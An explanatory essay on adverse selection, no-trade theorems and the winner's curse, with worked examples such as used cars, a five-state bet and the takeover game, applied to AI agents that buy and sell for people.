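# AI agents and offers from better-informed counterparts: no-trade theorems, adverse selection and the winner's curse

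## What an offer tells the one who receives it

An offer is evidence about what the deal is worth, because the party making it often knows something the other side does not and might not have made it if the facts were different. Economists have studied the consequences since the 1960s, mostly through the examples of used cars, insurance, auctions and shares. The same reasoning now applies to AI systems that buy, sell and bargain for people.

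A stranger offers to sell a used car for 6,000 dollars. Cars of that make and age are worth 7,000 on average, and this one looks fine, but there is no mechanic nearby to inspect it. If the car had been chosen at random, the buyer could expect to gain 1,000 dollars. But its owner, who has driven it for years, chose to offer it at that price. Even without an inspection, the buyer should consider what that choice implies about the car's value.

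### The terms

The buyer here is an *agent*, a party that decides for itself or for someone else, called its *principal*. The *counterpart* is the party on the other side of an offer, bet, auction or negotiation.

*Private information* is what one party to a deal knows about it and the other does not. For example, a car's owner may know that the gearbox slips on cold mornings. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which made used cars the standard example, explains where such knowledge comes from. The buyer of a new car knows only what share of new cars turn out well. After driving the car for a while, the owner can judge its quality much more accurately, and a later buyer has no easy way to learn what the owner knows.

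How much this matters depends on the kind of value at stake. A good has a *private value* when each party knows what it is worth to itself and nothing the others know would change that. It has a *common value* when it is worth the same to everyone but the parties have different evidence about how much. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) illustrates private value with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, and common value with a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. Most goods have both kinds of value. A family, for example, values a house partly for its floor plan and partly for what the next buyer will pay. Other people's eagerness or reluctance is no reason to revise one's own valuation of the dinner, but it is a reason to revise one's valuation of the diamond, because the other dealers may have looked more closely.

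A *reservation price* is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who hopes to pay 500 dollars for a product but would pay up to 1,000 if necessary, so the user's reservation price is 1,000. This is also private information, and the user has good reason to hide it. A buyer whose reservation price leaks pays more, but the quality of the product doesn't change. Much of the experimental work on AI bargaining, including *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), varies who knows whose reservation price. The stranger's car poses a different problem because the hidden information is about the car itself.

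*Gains from trade* are the total amount by which a deal makes the buyer and seller better off, because the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If an owner would accept 6,000 for a car that is worth 7,500 to a buyer, the gains are 1,500, whatever price they agree on. Such gains do not guarantee a sale. In Akerlof's model, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, yet no car is sold.

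That failure comes from *adverse selection*. Counterparts with private information choose which deals to offer or accept, so the deals a party gets are worse than average. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) credits insurers with coining the phrase and gives the extreme example of a man who knows he will die tomorrow, to whom life insurance at the average price looks like a very good deal. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Adverse Selection* asks students to search eBay for Picassos and consider what they can infer about them. The listings are probably fakes, since the owner of a real Picasso has better places to sell it.

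### The value of a car, given that someone is selling it

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall. For a car that is either good or bad, with an offer as the evidence:

P(good | offer) = P(offer | good) × P(good) / [P(offer | good) × P(good) + P(offer | bad) × P(bad)]

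The vertical bar means "given that".

Now some numbers. A car is worth 10,000 or 4,000 with equal chance, and the seller knows which. Owners of bad cars always sell at 6,000. Owners of good cars sell at that price one time in five, perhaps because they need cash this week. Then

P(good | offer) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

and the expected value of a car on offer is (1/6 × 10,000) + (5/6 × 4,000) = 5,000.

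Suppose 100 people each own a car, and 50 of the cars are good ones worth 10,000 each while the other 50 are bad ones worth 4,000 each. At a price of 6,000, 10 owners of good cars sell, as do all 50 owners of bad cars. The 60 cars for sale are worth 300,000 together, or 5,000 each on average, so a buyer who takes all of them pays 360,000 and loses 60,000. The buyer loses even though the price is 1,000 below the average value of all 100 cars, because it is 1,000 above the average value of the 60 for sale.

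Those two averages are E[value], the expected value of a car of this type, and E[value | the counterpart offers or accepts], which is the one that matters. This is true whoever names a price first. If the buyer offers 6,000, the owners who accept are the same ones who would have advertised at 6,000, so acceptance lowers the car's expected value just as the advertisement would have. A careful buyer therefore uses *conditioning on acceptance*, which means working out the second average before naming a price, on the assumption that the counterpart will agree to it.

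The outcome of the example depends mostly on the share of good-car owners who will sell at 6,000. Changing only that share gives the following results.

| Share of good-car owners who sell at 6,000 | Chance that an offered car is good | Expected value of an offered car | Buyer's average result at 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | loses 2,000 |
| One in five | 1/6 | 5,000 | loses 1,000 |
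| Half | 1/3 | 6,000 | breaks even |
| All | 1/2 | 7,000 | gains 1,000 |

In the last row, the offer tells the buyer nothing about the car's quality. Good and bad cars are equally likely to come up for sale, as they might be if the seller were a rental firm that clears out its whole fleet every two years, so the naive estimate is correct. An offer can even be a good sign. Macmillan's chapter points out that some people who buy insurance are cautious people who buckle their seatbelts, keep to the speed limit and cost the insurer less than average. What an offer reveals therefore depends on who else would have made it and in what proportions, which a buyer facing a stranger seldom knows precisely.

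The buyer's own needs also matter. A buyer who lives an hour's walk from the nearest bus stop might value any car at 1,500 more than its market value. That buyer can pay 6,000 in the one-in-five case and still gain 500 on average.

### Why a deal can look good

Treynor (1981) observed in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* that the person on the other side of a trade comes from the small group who have a reason to trade, although investors naturally picture a random member of the investing public. He thought that the other side's reason can cost an investor far more than commissions and taxes. He had already sorted traders by their reasons in "The Only Game in Town" (1971), which he published under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot (American Finance Association, *In Memoriam Treynor*). As Brigida (2022) summarizes it in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description*, a dealer who quotes prices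 trades with people who know something the market does not, people who wrongly think they do, and people with ordinary investment purposes. The dealer generally loses to the first group and gains from the other two.

The stranger with the car could belong to any of these groups. Perhaps both sides can gain from the trade. If she is moving overseas next week, the car will soon be useless to her, so she may offer a perfectly sound car at a low price to sell it in time. Such reasons are common. Macmillan's chapter puts used-vehicle sales in the United States at about 35 million in one year, which would be hard to explain if only the owners of bad cars sold. Another Macmillan textbook notes that people with a compelling reason to sell, such as a move abroad, make a point of mentioning it. The owner of a bad car can tell the same story, so the buyer should give it weight only to the extent that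 it can be checked.

The seller may instead have made a mistake, such as misreading the model year or not knowing that collectors want this engine. The car is then worth more than she thinks, and the buyer profits at her expense. Buyers have reason to be careful with this explanation because it flatters them. In *Noise*, Black (1986) argued about share trading that when two people trade on different information, anyone who knew what both of them know would see that one side is making a mistake. The buyer can't tell from the offer alone which side that is. Black added that people who trade on worthless information commonly believe it is real, and that even well-informed traders can never be sure they aren't doing the same, since the market price may already reflect what they know. A buyer therefore needs a specific reason to attribute a low price to the seller's error. The buyer has one if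 the seller inherited the car and has never driven it, and the buyer has spent the morning studying that model's sales records.

The remaining possibility is that she knows more. If the gearbox is failing and a repair would cost 3,000, then 6,000 is a good price for her to get. The apparent discount is no more than the amount by which the defect lowers the market value.

Any of the three explanations can lie behind the same advertisement at the same price, so the buyer has to judge how likely each one is. In the worked example, the owners of bad cars are the better-informed sellers, while one in five owners of good cars sells, and does so out of need. Owners who underprice good cars by mistake would raise that share. Anything that makes need or error more likely moves the buyer down the table, toward the rows where 6,000 is a fair price or a bargain.

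People do a rough version of this sorting without any theory. Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'* describes ten experiments led by the psychologist Andrew Vonasch. In the first, nearly 40 percent of participants ate a free cookie, but only about 20 percent did when the offer included two dollars. The other nine used online questionnaires, with more than 4,000 participants, on offers such as very high wages for construction work and very cheap flights. Past a certain point, more money made people less likely to accept. Vonasch argues that people imagine a hidden drawback when they see no motive for such generosity. An explanation for the offer helped, even an unattractive one. Participants were more willing to take the cheap flight once they learned that its seats were very uncomfortable. A known defect that explains the price gives people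 less reason to suspect unknown ones. Answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence than purchases, and the suspicion was sometimes mistaken, as when people turned down the cookie and two dollars because they imagined that someone had tampered with the cookie.

### Why AI agents meet the question so often

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account, so that it can search, make offers and buy things on its principal's behalf through the text it writes.

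Agents of this kind already trade for people. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listings, worth a total of just over 4,000 dollars, without going back to their principals for approval. In one negotiation a seller's agent asked about 75 dollars for a folding bicycle and volunteered that it was ten years old and needed some work. The buyer's agent cited the repairs and got the price down to 65. The traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A stranger would have had less reason to disclose the bicycle's condition.

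Outside the office, agents will usually deal with strangers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) predicts that both shoppers and merchants will have agents negotiate for them, directly with each other. There seems to be demand for this. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reads the success of Muse, an agent from Meta, as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases for them. Sellers are less keen. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how far to let shopping agents into their sites, and that Amazon blocks outside ones. This is a small case of selection, since the shops that admit an agent are not a random sample, though it is hard to say whether they are better or worse than the rest.

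A wrong estimate costs more when an agent trades in volume. A person who overpays for one car loses 1,000 dollars and learns from it, but an agent with a standing rule to buy whenever the price is below the average for that model of car loses 1,000 dollars per car for as long as the rule stands. The owners of bad cars have the most to gain from finding the rule. Trading quickly also rules out the usual remedies, such as sleeping on the offer or asking a friend who knows about gearboxes. And an agent that deals with unknown accounts lacks the hold that people have over sellers they know. In an example from Macmillan's chapter, a brother who sells his sister a bad car can expect to suffer for it in other ways.

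This matters because language models may not draw the inference by themselves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which ran 1,772 simulated prediction markets (markets in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens), treats it as an open question how far models can work out what other traders know from watching them buy and sell. People do this routinely, but it isn't obvious that training teaches a model to do it.

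## Why private information alone should not produce a trade

The stranger's car is a risky purchase because only its owner knows about the gearbox. Suppose instead that both parties have private information about the same asset, and each has concluded that a trade at today's price would be profitable. Between 1976 and 1982, economists proved several results, called *no-trade theorems*, showing that rational parties in this position should not trade unless they also have some other reason to. Many people would nonetheless give private information as the usual reason for buying and selling shares.

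### Why two opinions cannot stay apart

The earliest result concerns opinions rather than trade. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and updates their probability for some event. Aumann proved that if the two updated probabilities are *common knowledge*, they are equal. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, if two people see a glass break and see each other watching, it is common knowledge between them that the glass broke.

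His example is a coin whose bias could be anything, with every bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if each has tossed the coin several times and neither knows how many times the other tossed it. Someone who got three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the other person can no longer work out the tosses from the figure. But the theorem implies that if the two keep revising their figures and announcing the new ones, the figures will eventually match.

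Aumann thought the proof trivial once he had the right definitions. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ann puts the probability of an event at 2/3 and Bob puts it at 1/3. Then there is a set of possible situations, which both know they are in, where Ann would say 2/3 whatever she had observed. The probability of the event across the whole set must be 2/3, because it is an average of figures that are all 2/3. The same reasoning about Bob makes it 1/3. Ann and Bob started from the same prior, so the probability can't be both.

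### A bet that both sides like and neither should take

*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) applies the idea to bets. In its model, two people with a common prior discuss a proposed bet, and each knows what kinds of things the other could have learned. Just discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

In a small example of this, five states of the world are equally likely, and A and B each learn something about which one has occurred. A pays B in the states where the payment is negative.

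| State | B pays A | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose state 4 has occurred. A knows only that the state is 3 or 4, so A sees an equal chance of winning 3 or losing 2, an average gain of 0.5. B knows only that it is 4 or 5 and sees an equal chance of winning 2 or losing 1, which also averages 0.5. By the same calculation, both expect to gain in every state from 2 to 5. State 1 is the only state in which B knows the bet will lose.

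That one refusal is enough to destroy the bet everywhere:

1. In state 1, B knows that the bet will cost 5, and refuses.
2. When A knows that the state is 1 or 2, B will accept only in state 2, where A loses 4. So A refuses.
3. When B knows that the state is 2 or 3, A will accept only in state 3, where B loses 3. So B refuses.
4. When A knows that the state is 3 or 4, B will accept only in state 4, where A loses 2. So A refuses.
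5. When B knows that the state is 4 or 5, A will accept only in state 5, where B loses 1. So B refuses.

A would still like to bet in state 5, but B no longer will.

B's refusal in state 1 matters even when state 4 has occurred and both parties know that it isn't state 1. In state 4, A knows that B expects to gain, and B knows that A knows this. But A can't rule out state 3. In state 3, B couldn't rule out state 2, and in state 2, A couldn't rule out state 1, where B refuses. So A does not know that B knows that A knows that B expects to gain. Each side expects to gain and knows that the other does too, but this is not common knowledge.

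Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give the example of a one-dollar bet at even odds in which each side thinks it has a 2/3 chance of winning. Naive bettors accept. Bettors who ask what they can infer from the other side's acceptance also accept, because they find that the other side would accept in any situation they consider possible. Bettors who follow this reasoning to its end find that the bet can take effect in only one situation, where the chances are even, so anyone even slightly risk-averse refuses.

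### The general theorem

Milgrom and Stokey begin with a grain trader who gets a private crop report halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their theorem assumes that traders never prefer a gamble to a sure amount equal to its average, and that the initial allocation is efficient, meaning that no trade planned before the news could make one trader better off without making another worse off. The second assumption would be true if the traders had just finished a round of trading on complete, competitive markets.

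A common prior is enough for the theorem, but Milgrom and Stokey assume only a weaker condition they call concordant beliefs. The traders may disagree about how likely a poor harvest is, as long as they agree on how likely any given report would be if the harvest were poor.

Each trader then receives private information, and someone proposes a trade. If it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading, then every trader is indifferent to it. If every trader is also strictly risk-averse, no actual trade can meet these conditions.

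The proof turns a trade made after the news into a plan made before it. Common knowledge means that there is a set of states, R, which all the traders know they are in, and that in every state in R each trader would want the trade or at least not mind it. Averaging over R gives, for every trader,

E[utility with the trade | R] ≥ E[utility without the trade | R]

Suppose that for one trader the left side is strictly greater. Before any news arrived, the traders could have agreed to make this trade if the state turned out to be in R, and otherwise to do nothing. That plan would have made one of them better off and nobody worse off. But the initial allocation was efficient, so no such plan exists. (Concordant beliefs matter because the plan's payments depend on the news as well as on the harvest. Traders who agree on how to read the news, and who don't like risk for its own sake, lose nothing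 by averaging those payments over the news.)

In the five-state bet, the overlaps in what A and B know link all the states together, so R would have to include state 1, where B refuses. B would also have rejected the bet as a plan made in advance, because before either of them learned anything, it was worth an average of 0.6 to A and −0.6 to B.

The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him.

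Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, proved a version for markets, where traders respond to a price instead of a proposal. In a purely speculative market, gains and losses add up to zero and nobody trades to insure against a risk. Traders who are free to stay out must expect at least to break even, given what they know and what the price reveals. Since the gains add up to zero, each trader's expected gain must be zero. Tirole gives the example of a speaker who opens a seminar with a doubtful proposition. Listeners who know nothing about it won't bet against someone who has worked on the topic. Only a listener with a counterexample would bet, and since the speaker can work this out, the speaker shouldn't bet either.

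Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can still move to reflect everything the traders know without anyone trading. The grain trader can't profit from the report, however small his share of the market, because any attempt to trade on it reveals it.

### What brings trade back

People trade all the time, so the assumptions must often fail. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) describes a large literature on what happens when the common prior, common knowledge or full rationality is missing.

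Trade is easiest to explain when both sides gain from it. Suppose A and B each receive a benefit in every state if the five-state bet goes ahead, as a farmer and a miller might from fixing next year's wheat price. The chain of refusals then stops at the first person whose benefit outweighs the loss.

| Benefit to each side | States in which the bet goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 1.5 | 5 |
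| 2.5 | 4 and 5 |
| 3.5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 4.5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

With a benefit of 2.5, for example, A accepts after learning that the state is 3 or 4. The bet takes effect only in state 4, where A loses 2 but still comes out 0.5 ahead. If the benefit is 0.5 each, the bet is jointly worthwhile in every state but never goes ahead. The gains have to be large compared with what each party could lose because of what the other knows.

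In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) calculated the same relationship for a more realistic market, in which two people trade an asset worth 50 pence on average and each receives a bonus for trading. When both have a lot of private information, rational traders would complete at most 2 percent of possible trades with a bonus of 2 pence, 14 percent with 5 pence and 43 percent with 8 pence. When they have less, the maximums for the same bonuses are 8, 62 and 97 percent.

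A bonus is a simple stand-in for gains that usually come from elsewhere. Tirole points out that a trader who already holds a risky position may accept an expected loss to reduce the risk, as people do when they buy insurance. A trader who enjoys risk may also accept an expected loss.

Different priors can lead to a trade in another way. Suppose two people with no inside knowledge disagree about a horse, one giving it a 60 percent chance of winning and the other 40 percent. If they bet 100 each at even odds, both expect to gain 20, and they can tell each other so without changing either opinion. Different priors would not make the five-state bet acceptable, because each refusal depends on a single state in which the loss is certain, however likely anyone thought that state was beforehand.

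Not every difference of opinion has this effect. Grain traders who disagree about the harvest will have traded on that disagreement before the news arrives. They trade again if they disagree about what the news means, for example if one thinks heavy rain will help the crop and another thinks it will cause rot. Angrisani and colleagues credit Morris (1994) with working out exactly when the no-trade result survives different priors. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, measures the distance between priors on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows that it limits how much both sides can expect to gain when those expectations are common knowledge. If the distance is 0.05 and the most that can change hands is 100, it can't be common knowledge that each side expects to gain 5.

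The remaining assumption is that each side trusts the other to reason correctly. Suppose A knows that the state is 1 or 2 and thinks that B might accept by mistake in state 1, with probability p. A's expected payoff is then proportional to 5p − 4, so A should bet only if p is above 4/5. The corresponding thresholds for the next three refusals are 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, so small doubts don't change either side's decision. This fits a result that Angrisani and colleagues attribute to Sonsino (1998), that such bets generally still collapse when there is a small chance of mistaken acceptance. A probability of one half is more plausible when the mistake is failing to complete a long chain of reasoning. If B thinks that A has probably not got that far, B has a reason to bet in states 4 and 5, relying on A's error, and A may be relying on B's error in the same way.

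Traders may also process information in ways that violate Bayes' rule. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each start with 5 units of a good in all three possible states. After a public announcement that they interpret differently, both prefer a deal in which Alice has 5.30 units in the middle state and 4.81 in the others, and Bob has the rest. Neither needed the deal as insurance, since each already had 5 units in every state. Tirole adds that people who buy or sell at any price also make trade possible, because everyone else can profit at their expense, and that such traders help keep real markets open.

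### Whether different priors are a mistake

How far the theorems apply to sensible people depends largely on the assumption of a common prior, which economists dispute. Aumann attributes the strongest defence of it to John Harsanyi, who argued that two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, people who still disagree after comparing their information have either not finished comparing it or made a mistake.

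Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, as quoted by Econlib, that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so merely learning it should remove any disagreement that comes from different information. This would not take impossibly long. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two people with a common prior can come within ε of agreement, with probability 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Coming within 0.1 with 90 percent probability would take roughly a thousand messages, up to a constant factor, however complicated the subject.

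Yet people who respect each other still disagree. Aumann acknowledged that this fact, combined with his theorem, might count as evidence against Harsanyi, though he didn't think it conclusive. People may respect each other's judgment and still suspect each other of systematic bias or of ignoring unpleasant facts. Their disagreement then comes from error, or suspicion of error, and their priors could still be the same.

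The case against assuming a common prior is that information and logic do not always determine which prior to start from. It is natural to treat every bias of an unfamiliar coin as equally likely, but the success of a new company has no comparable starting point. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* rejects the common prior as a general assumption about humans and AI systems, since an AI can't be expected to share one with every person on every task. *Bargaining Over Bets* goes further by assuming different priors and studying how people who have them might benefit from betting.

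Actual disagreements can't settle the dispute, because different priors and mistakes would both produce them. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves a form of the converse of the no-trade theorem: if the parties' beliefs could not have come from a common prior, there is some trade they would all agree to. Willingness to bet could therefore be a sign of different priors, but someone who has overlooked what the other side knows would be just as willing. "We just have different priors" is a convenient explanation for a bettor, but it is weak when the counterpart has had better access to the facts. It is more plausible when both have seen the same evidence and can say where they read it differently.

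### Tests with people and with language models

Ordinary market data can't show whether people follow the theorem, because nobody can observe what each investor knew or why they traded. Some data do suggest that people trade too readily. Angrisani and colleagues cite Odean (1999), who looked at customers of a discount broker and set aside trades that a need for cash, rebalancing or tax might explain. The remaining trades lost money on average, even before trading costs.

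Angrisani and colleagues ran an experimental market in which they controlled the information. They recruited 280 people, mostly students at University College London, and assigned 40 to each of seven versions. The asset's value, between 0 and 100 pence, was the sum of two clues and random noise. Participants first spent 30 rounds learning how the clues related to the value. In 30 further rounds, they typically saw one clue each and named a price at which they would buy and a price at which they would sell. The computer matched each person with four others who had seen the other clue, and two people traded whenever one's buying price was higher than the other's selling price. In some versions, both sides of a trade received a 5-pence bonus, which created gains from trade. The table gives the share of matches that ended in a trade.

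| Information | Bonus | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clue each, little noise | None | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| One clue each, little noise | 5 pence | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| One clue each, much noise | None | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| One clue each, much noise | 5 pence | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| Both clues for everyone, much noise | None | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Both clues for one side only, much noise | None | 23.5% | 11.5% |

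Participants learned to trade less without the bonus by losing money, rather than by reasoning their way to the no-trade result. In the opening rounds, they traded about as often without the bonus as with it. After losses, they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Where there was little noise, trade without the bonus fell by three quarters. It fell less where noise was high, perhaps because participants could blame their losses on bad luck.

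The experiment also gives a reason to expect some trade. Even when everyone had both clues, and so nobody had private information, about one match in ten ended in a trade. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that these trades came from boredom, experimentation and disagreement about what the clues meant. Much of the trade that remained in the noisy market may therefore have had little to do with traders neglecting the other side's clue.

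The theory was less accurate about how much people would trade when there were gains from trade. With the bonus and little noise, they traded in over 30 percent of matches at the end, more than twice the theoretical maximum of 14 percent. With the bonus and a lot of noise, they traded in about 20 percent, far below the maximum of 62 percent.

Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) ran the only other direct test that Angrisani and colleagues knew of. One of their sessions had a similar design, but without noise and with each participant always a buyer or always a seller. The share of matches with a trade fell from 31.7 percent in the first ten rounds to 21.7 percent in the next ten. Their other versions showed smaller declines or increases. A single session is not much evidence, and 20 rounds may have been too few. The London market with little noise and no bonus would also have shown only a modest decline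 if it had stopped after 20 rounds.

Experiments on bets like the five-state one test the chain of refusals more directly. According to Angrisani and colleagues, Sonsino and co-authors (2002) found that people bet often and stopped only slowly. Søvik (2004) repeated the study with higher stakes and found much less betting, and the behaviour fitted two to four steps of reasoning. The five-state bet takes five steps, counting B's refusal in state 1. Later work explains such failures by *cursedness*, the degree to which a reasoner ignores the link between what a counterpart knows and what it does.

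No published experiment appears to test the no-trade prediction with language models. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) addresses the question only in theory, and it uses "trade" to mean that two agents with limited computing power keep adjusting their strategies without settling down, which is different from accepting a bet from someone who knows more.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* is the nearest experiment. It measures how well models infer what others know from their trades, but its models traded with an automated market maker, a program that fills every order, so they never faced a counterpart who could refuse. In the two easiest settings, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in a harder setting and to 0.5, no better than a guess, in a puzzle that requires more than two levels of reasoning about what others know.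 Three of the strongest models available in April 2026 did better in the easier settings but not in that puzzle, where they more often stayed near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. If two agents stopped reasoning after two steps in the five-state bet, they would refuse it in states 1 and 2 but still accept it in the other three.

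## Buying from a seller who knows the value

The no-trade theorems apply to deals that only move money from one side to the other. In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, private information also prevents sales that would benefit both sides.

### How the market closes

In the model, car quality is spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, only the owner knows a particular car's quality, and a buyer values any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car sells at the same price.

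Suppose the cars are worth between 0 and 20,000 dollars to their owners. The average car is then worth 10,000 to its owner and 15,000 to a buyer, so buyers begin by offering 15,000. Owners who value their cars at more than 15,000 keep them. The cars still for sale are worth 7,500 on average to their owners and 11,250 to buyers, who lower their offer to match. More owners withdraw, and the average falls again.

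| Buyers offer | Owners who sell | Average value to those owners | Average value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 75% | 7,500 | 11,250 |
| 11,250 | 56% | 5,625 | 8,438 |
| 8,438 | 42% | 4,219 | 6,328 |
| 6,328 | 32% | 3,164 | 4,746 |

The price keeps falling by a quarter each round, because at any price p the cars for sale are worth p/2 on average to their owners and only 0.75p to buyers. After ten rounds, buyers would offer less than 850 dollars and about 4 percent of owners would accept. Buyers who can work this out in advance make no offer.

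The owners of good cars could stop the decline by selling anyway, but none of them has a reason to. Akerlof points out that the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. An owner who sells an excellent car gets the price of an average one, and the sale slightly raises average quality, which benefits the other sellers.

The market closes completely here because the worst cars are worth nothing. If the cars were worth between 4,000 and 20,000 to their owners, the price would fall from 18,000 and settle at 12,000. At that price, the owners of the worse half sell. Their cars are worth an average of 8,000 to them and 12,000 to buyers, so buyers break even on average. The better half stay with their owners, although each would be worth at least 6,000 more to a buyer.

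Trade would be easy if the owners knew as little as the buyers. In the first example, owners would sell for anything above 10,000, buyers would pay up to 15,000, and every car could change hands at an average gain of 5,000. Akerlof uses this lost gain to measure the cost of dishonesty. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones harm the buyers they cheat and also prevent honest sales.

Akerlof's main real example was health insurance for Americans over 65, when few of them could buy it. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the cost of older customers, the healthiest drop out, and those who remain cost more on average. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did. The survey is only indirect evidence of this process. Insured men over 65 had average medical expenses of 70 dollars, compared with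 80 dollars for uninsured men, whereas selection by customers alone would have left insurers with the sicker ones. Akerlof took the figures as a sign that insurers were particularly careful about which older people they accepted.

### One bid for a firm

The same problem arises between a single buyer and a single seller. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, turned it into an exercise called "Acquiring a Company", now usually known as the takeover game. (The paper's title borrows a term from auctions, where it refers to the loss of a bidder who ignores what winning implies.)

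Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present owners, T's shares are worth anywhere from nothing, if the project fails, to 100 dollars each, if it succeeds completely, and every value in that range is equally likely. In every case, T is worth 50 percent more under A's management. A must make a single offer before the result is known. T answers after learning the result, and accepts any offer that is at least what the shares are worth to it.

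Let v be the value of a share to T, and let b be A's bid, which can be anything up to 100. T accepts when v is at most b. All values from 0 to b are equally likely, so after an acceptance:

- the average value to T is b/2;
- the average value to A is 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b;
- A's average result is 0.75b − b = −0.25b.

A therefore loses an average of a quarter of any bid that T accepts. If A bids 60 and T accepts, the shares are worth an average of 30 to T and 45 to A, so A loses 15. T accepts that bid 60 percent of the time, so it costs A an average of 9. Bidding more than 100 only raises the price, since T would always accept 100. The best bid is zero, which amounts to staying out, even though a sale would create value in every case except complete failure.

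### How large the gains must be

Now suppose the firm is worth k times as much to the buyer as to its owner. After an acceptance, it is worth kb/2 to the buyer on average, so the buyer's average result is

kb/2 − b = b(k − 2)/2

This is positive only if k is greater than 2. The table shows what happens with different multipliers.

| k | Average result when the owner accepts 60 | Best bid | Average profit from the best bid |
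|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | loses 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | loses 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | breaks even | any bid up to 100 | 0 |
| 2.5 | gains 15 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | gains 30 | 100 | 50 |

When the multiplier is exactly 2, a higher bid adds risk without changing the buyer's average result. *Contingent Processing in Strategic Reasoning* (Archibald and Wilcox, 2005) uses that value in its version of the game. When the multiplier is above 2, the buyer should bid 100 and buy the firm whatever it is worth.

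The threshold is 2 because the owner profits from knowing more. An owner who accepts b gives up a firm worth b/2 on average, and so makes an average profit of b/2. The sale creates an average gain of (k − 1)b/2. The buyer gets what remains after the owner's profit, which is positive only if k is greater than 2. When A bids 60 and k is 1.5, an average sale creates a gain of 15 but T makes 30, so A loses 15.

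More generally, a bid is worth making if, among the owners who would accept it, the average gain from trade is larger than the average amount by which the bid exceeds the firm's value to its owner. An agent that buys goods only to resell them at market value has a multiplier close to 1, so it gains little from trade and, on these assumptions, should buy nothing.

The need for a multiplier of 2 depends on the possible values starting at zero. A higher minimum value limits how bad the purchase can be. If the firm is worth between 20 and 120 to its owner and the multiplier is 1.5, any bid between 20 and 60 makes money on average, and the best bid, 40, earns an average of 1.

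The outcome also depends on how the buyer's gain varies with the firm's value. Samuelson and Bazerman used another version of the game in which the firm is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner and exactly 30 more than that to the buyer. A buyer who bids 30 gets a firm worth 15 on average to its owner and 45 to the buyer, for an average profit of 15. Since the owner accepts 30 percent of the time, the bid earns 4.50 on average. No other bid does better, and bids above 60 lose money. A fixed gain makes trade possible because it is as large for a nearly worthless firm as for an excellent one, whereas a 50 percent gain is tiny when the firm is nearly worthless. Even so, 70 percent of the possible sales don't happen at the buyer's best bid.

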